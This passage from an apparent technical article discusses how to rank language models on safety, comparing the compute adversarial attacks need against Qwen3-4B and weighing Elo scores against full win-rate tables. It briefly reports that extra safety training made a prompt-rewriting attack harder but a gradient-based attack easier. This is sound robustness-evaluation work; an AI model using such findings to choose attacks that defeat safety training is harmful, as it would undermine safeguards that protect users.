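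Measuring the compute an attack needs doesn't remove interactions between attacks and defenders either, so a single figure per model still depends on the choice of attacks. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to attack when another model rewrote the prompts, raising the compute needed from 31 to 45 trillion operations. But it made the gradient-based attack easier. The safety-trained version reached a 50% failure rate after 189 trillion operations, while the original never reached it within the limit.

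### When Elo is still the better choice

Elo scores, or the Bradley-Terry fit behind most of them, are still useful when there are many models and few comparisons per pair. Suppose a public site has 50 models and 25,000 decisive votes spread evenly over the 1,225 pairs. Each pair has about 20 votes, so its raw win rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The fit uses all the votes and estimates the difference between two similar models to within 30 Elo points, or about four percentage points. It can also estimate the difference for pairs that were never compared.

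A win rate based on 20 votes has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The fit predicts better than the raw win rates if its typical error from assuming additivity is smaller than that. In the test-case cycle that error is 17 points, so the raw win rates would predict better even with only 20 votes. But departures from additivity appear to be much smaller in general chat votes.

Tang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why Elo often works on data that break its assumptions. Its updates are a form of online gradient descent, a standard learning method. With suitable step sizes, Elo's average prediction loss approaches that of the best fixed set of scores, even if win rates are not additive or players change over time. This guarantee only covers predictions for matches that take place, so the order of models that rarely or never meet can still be wrong.

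Elo scores are also easy to read. A leaderboard can show one score per model, and the difference between two scores converts directly into a win rate. That conversion is reliable only when win rates are close to additive and the match schedule links all the models well.

Safety benchmarks, unlike voting sites, often compare every pair of models on the same prompts. If ten models each answer the same 5,000 prompts, every pair has 5,000 results. An evaluator with that much data can publish the failure rates and the full table of win rates, and has little to gain from Elo.
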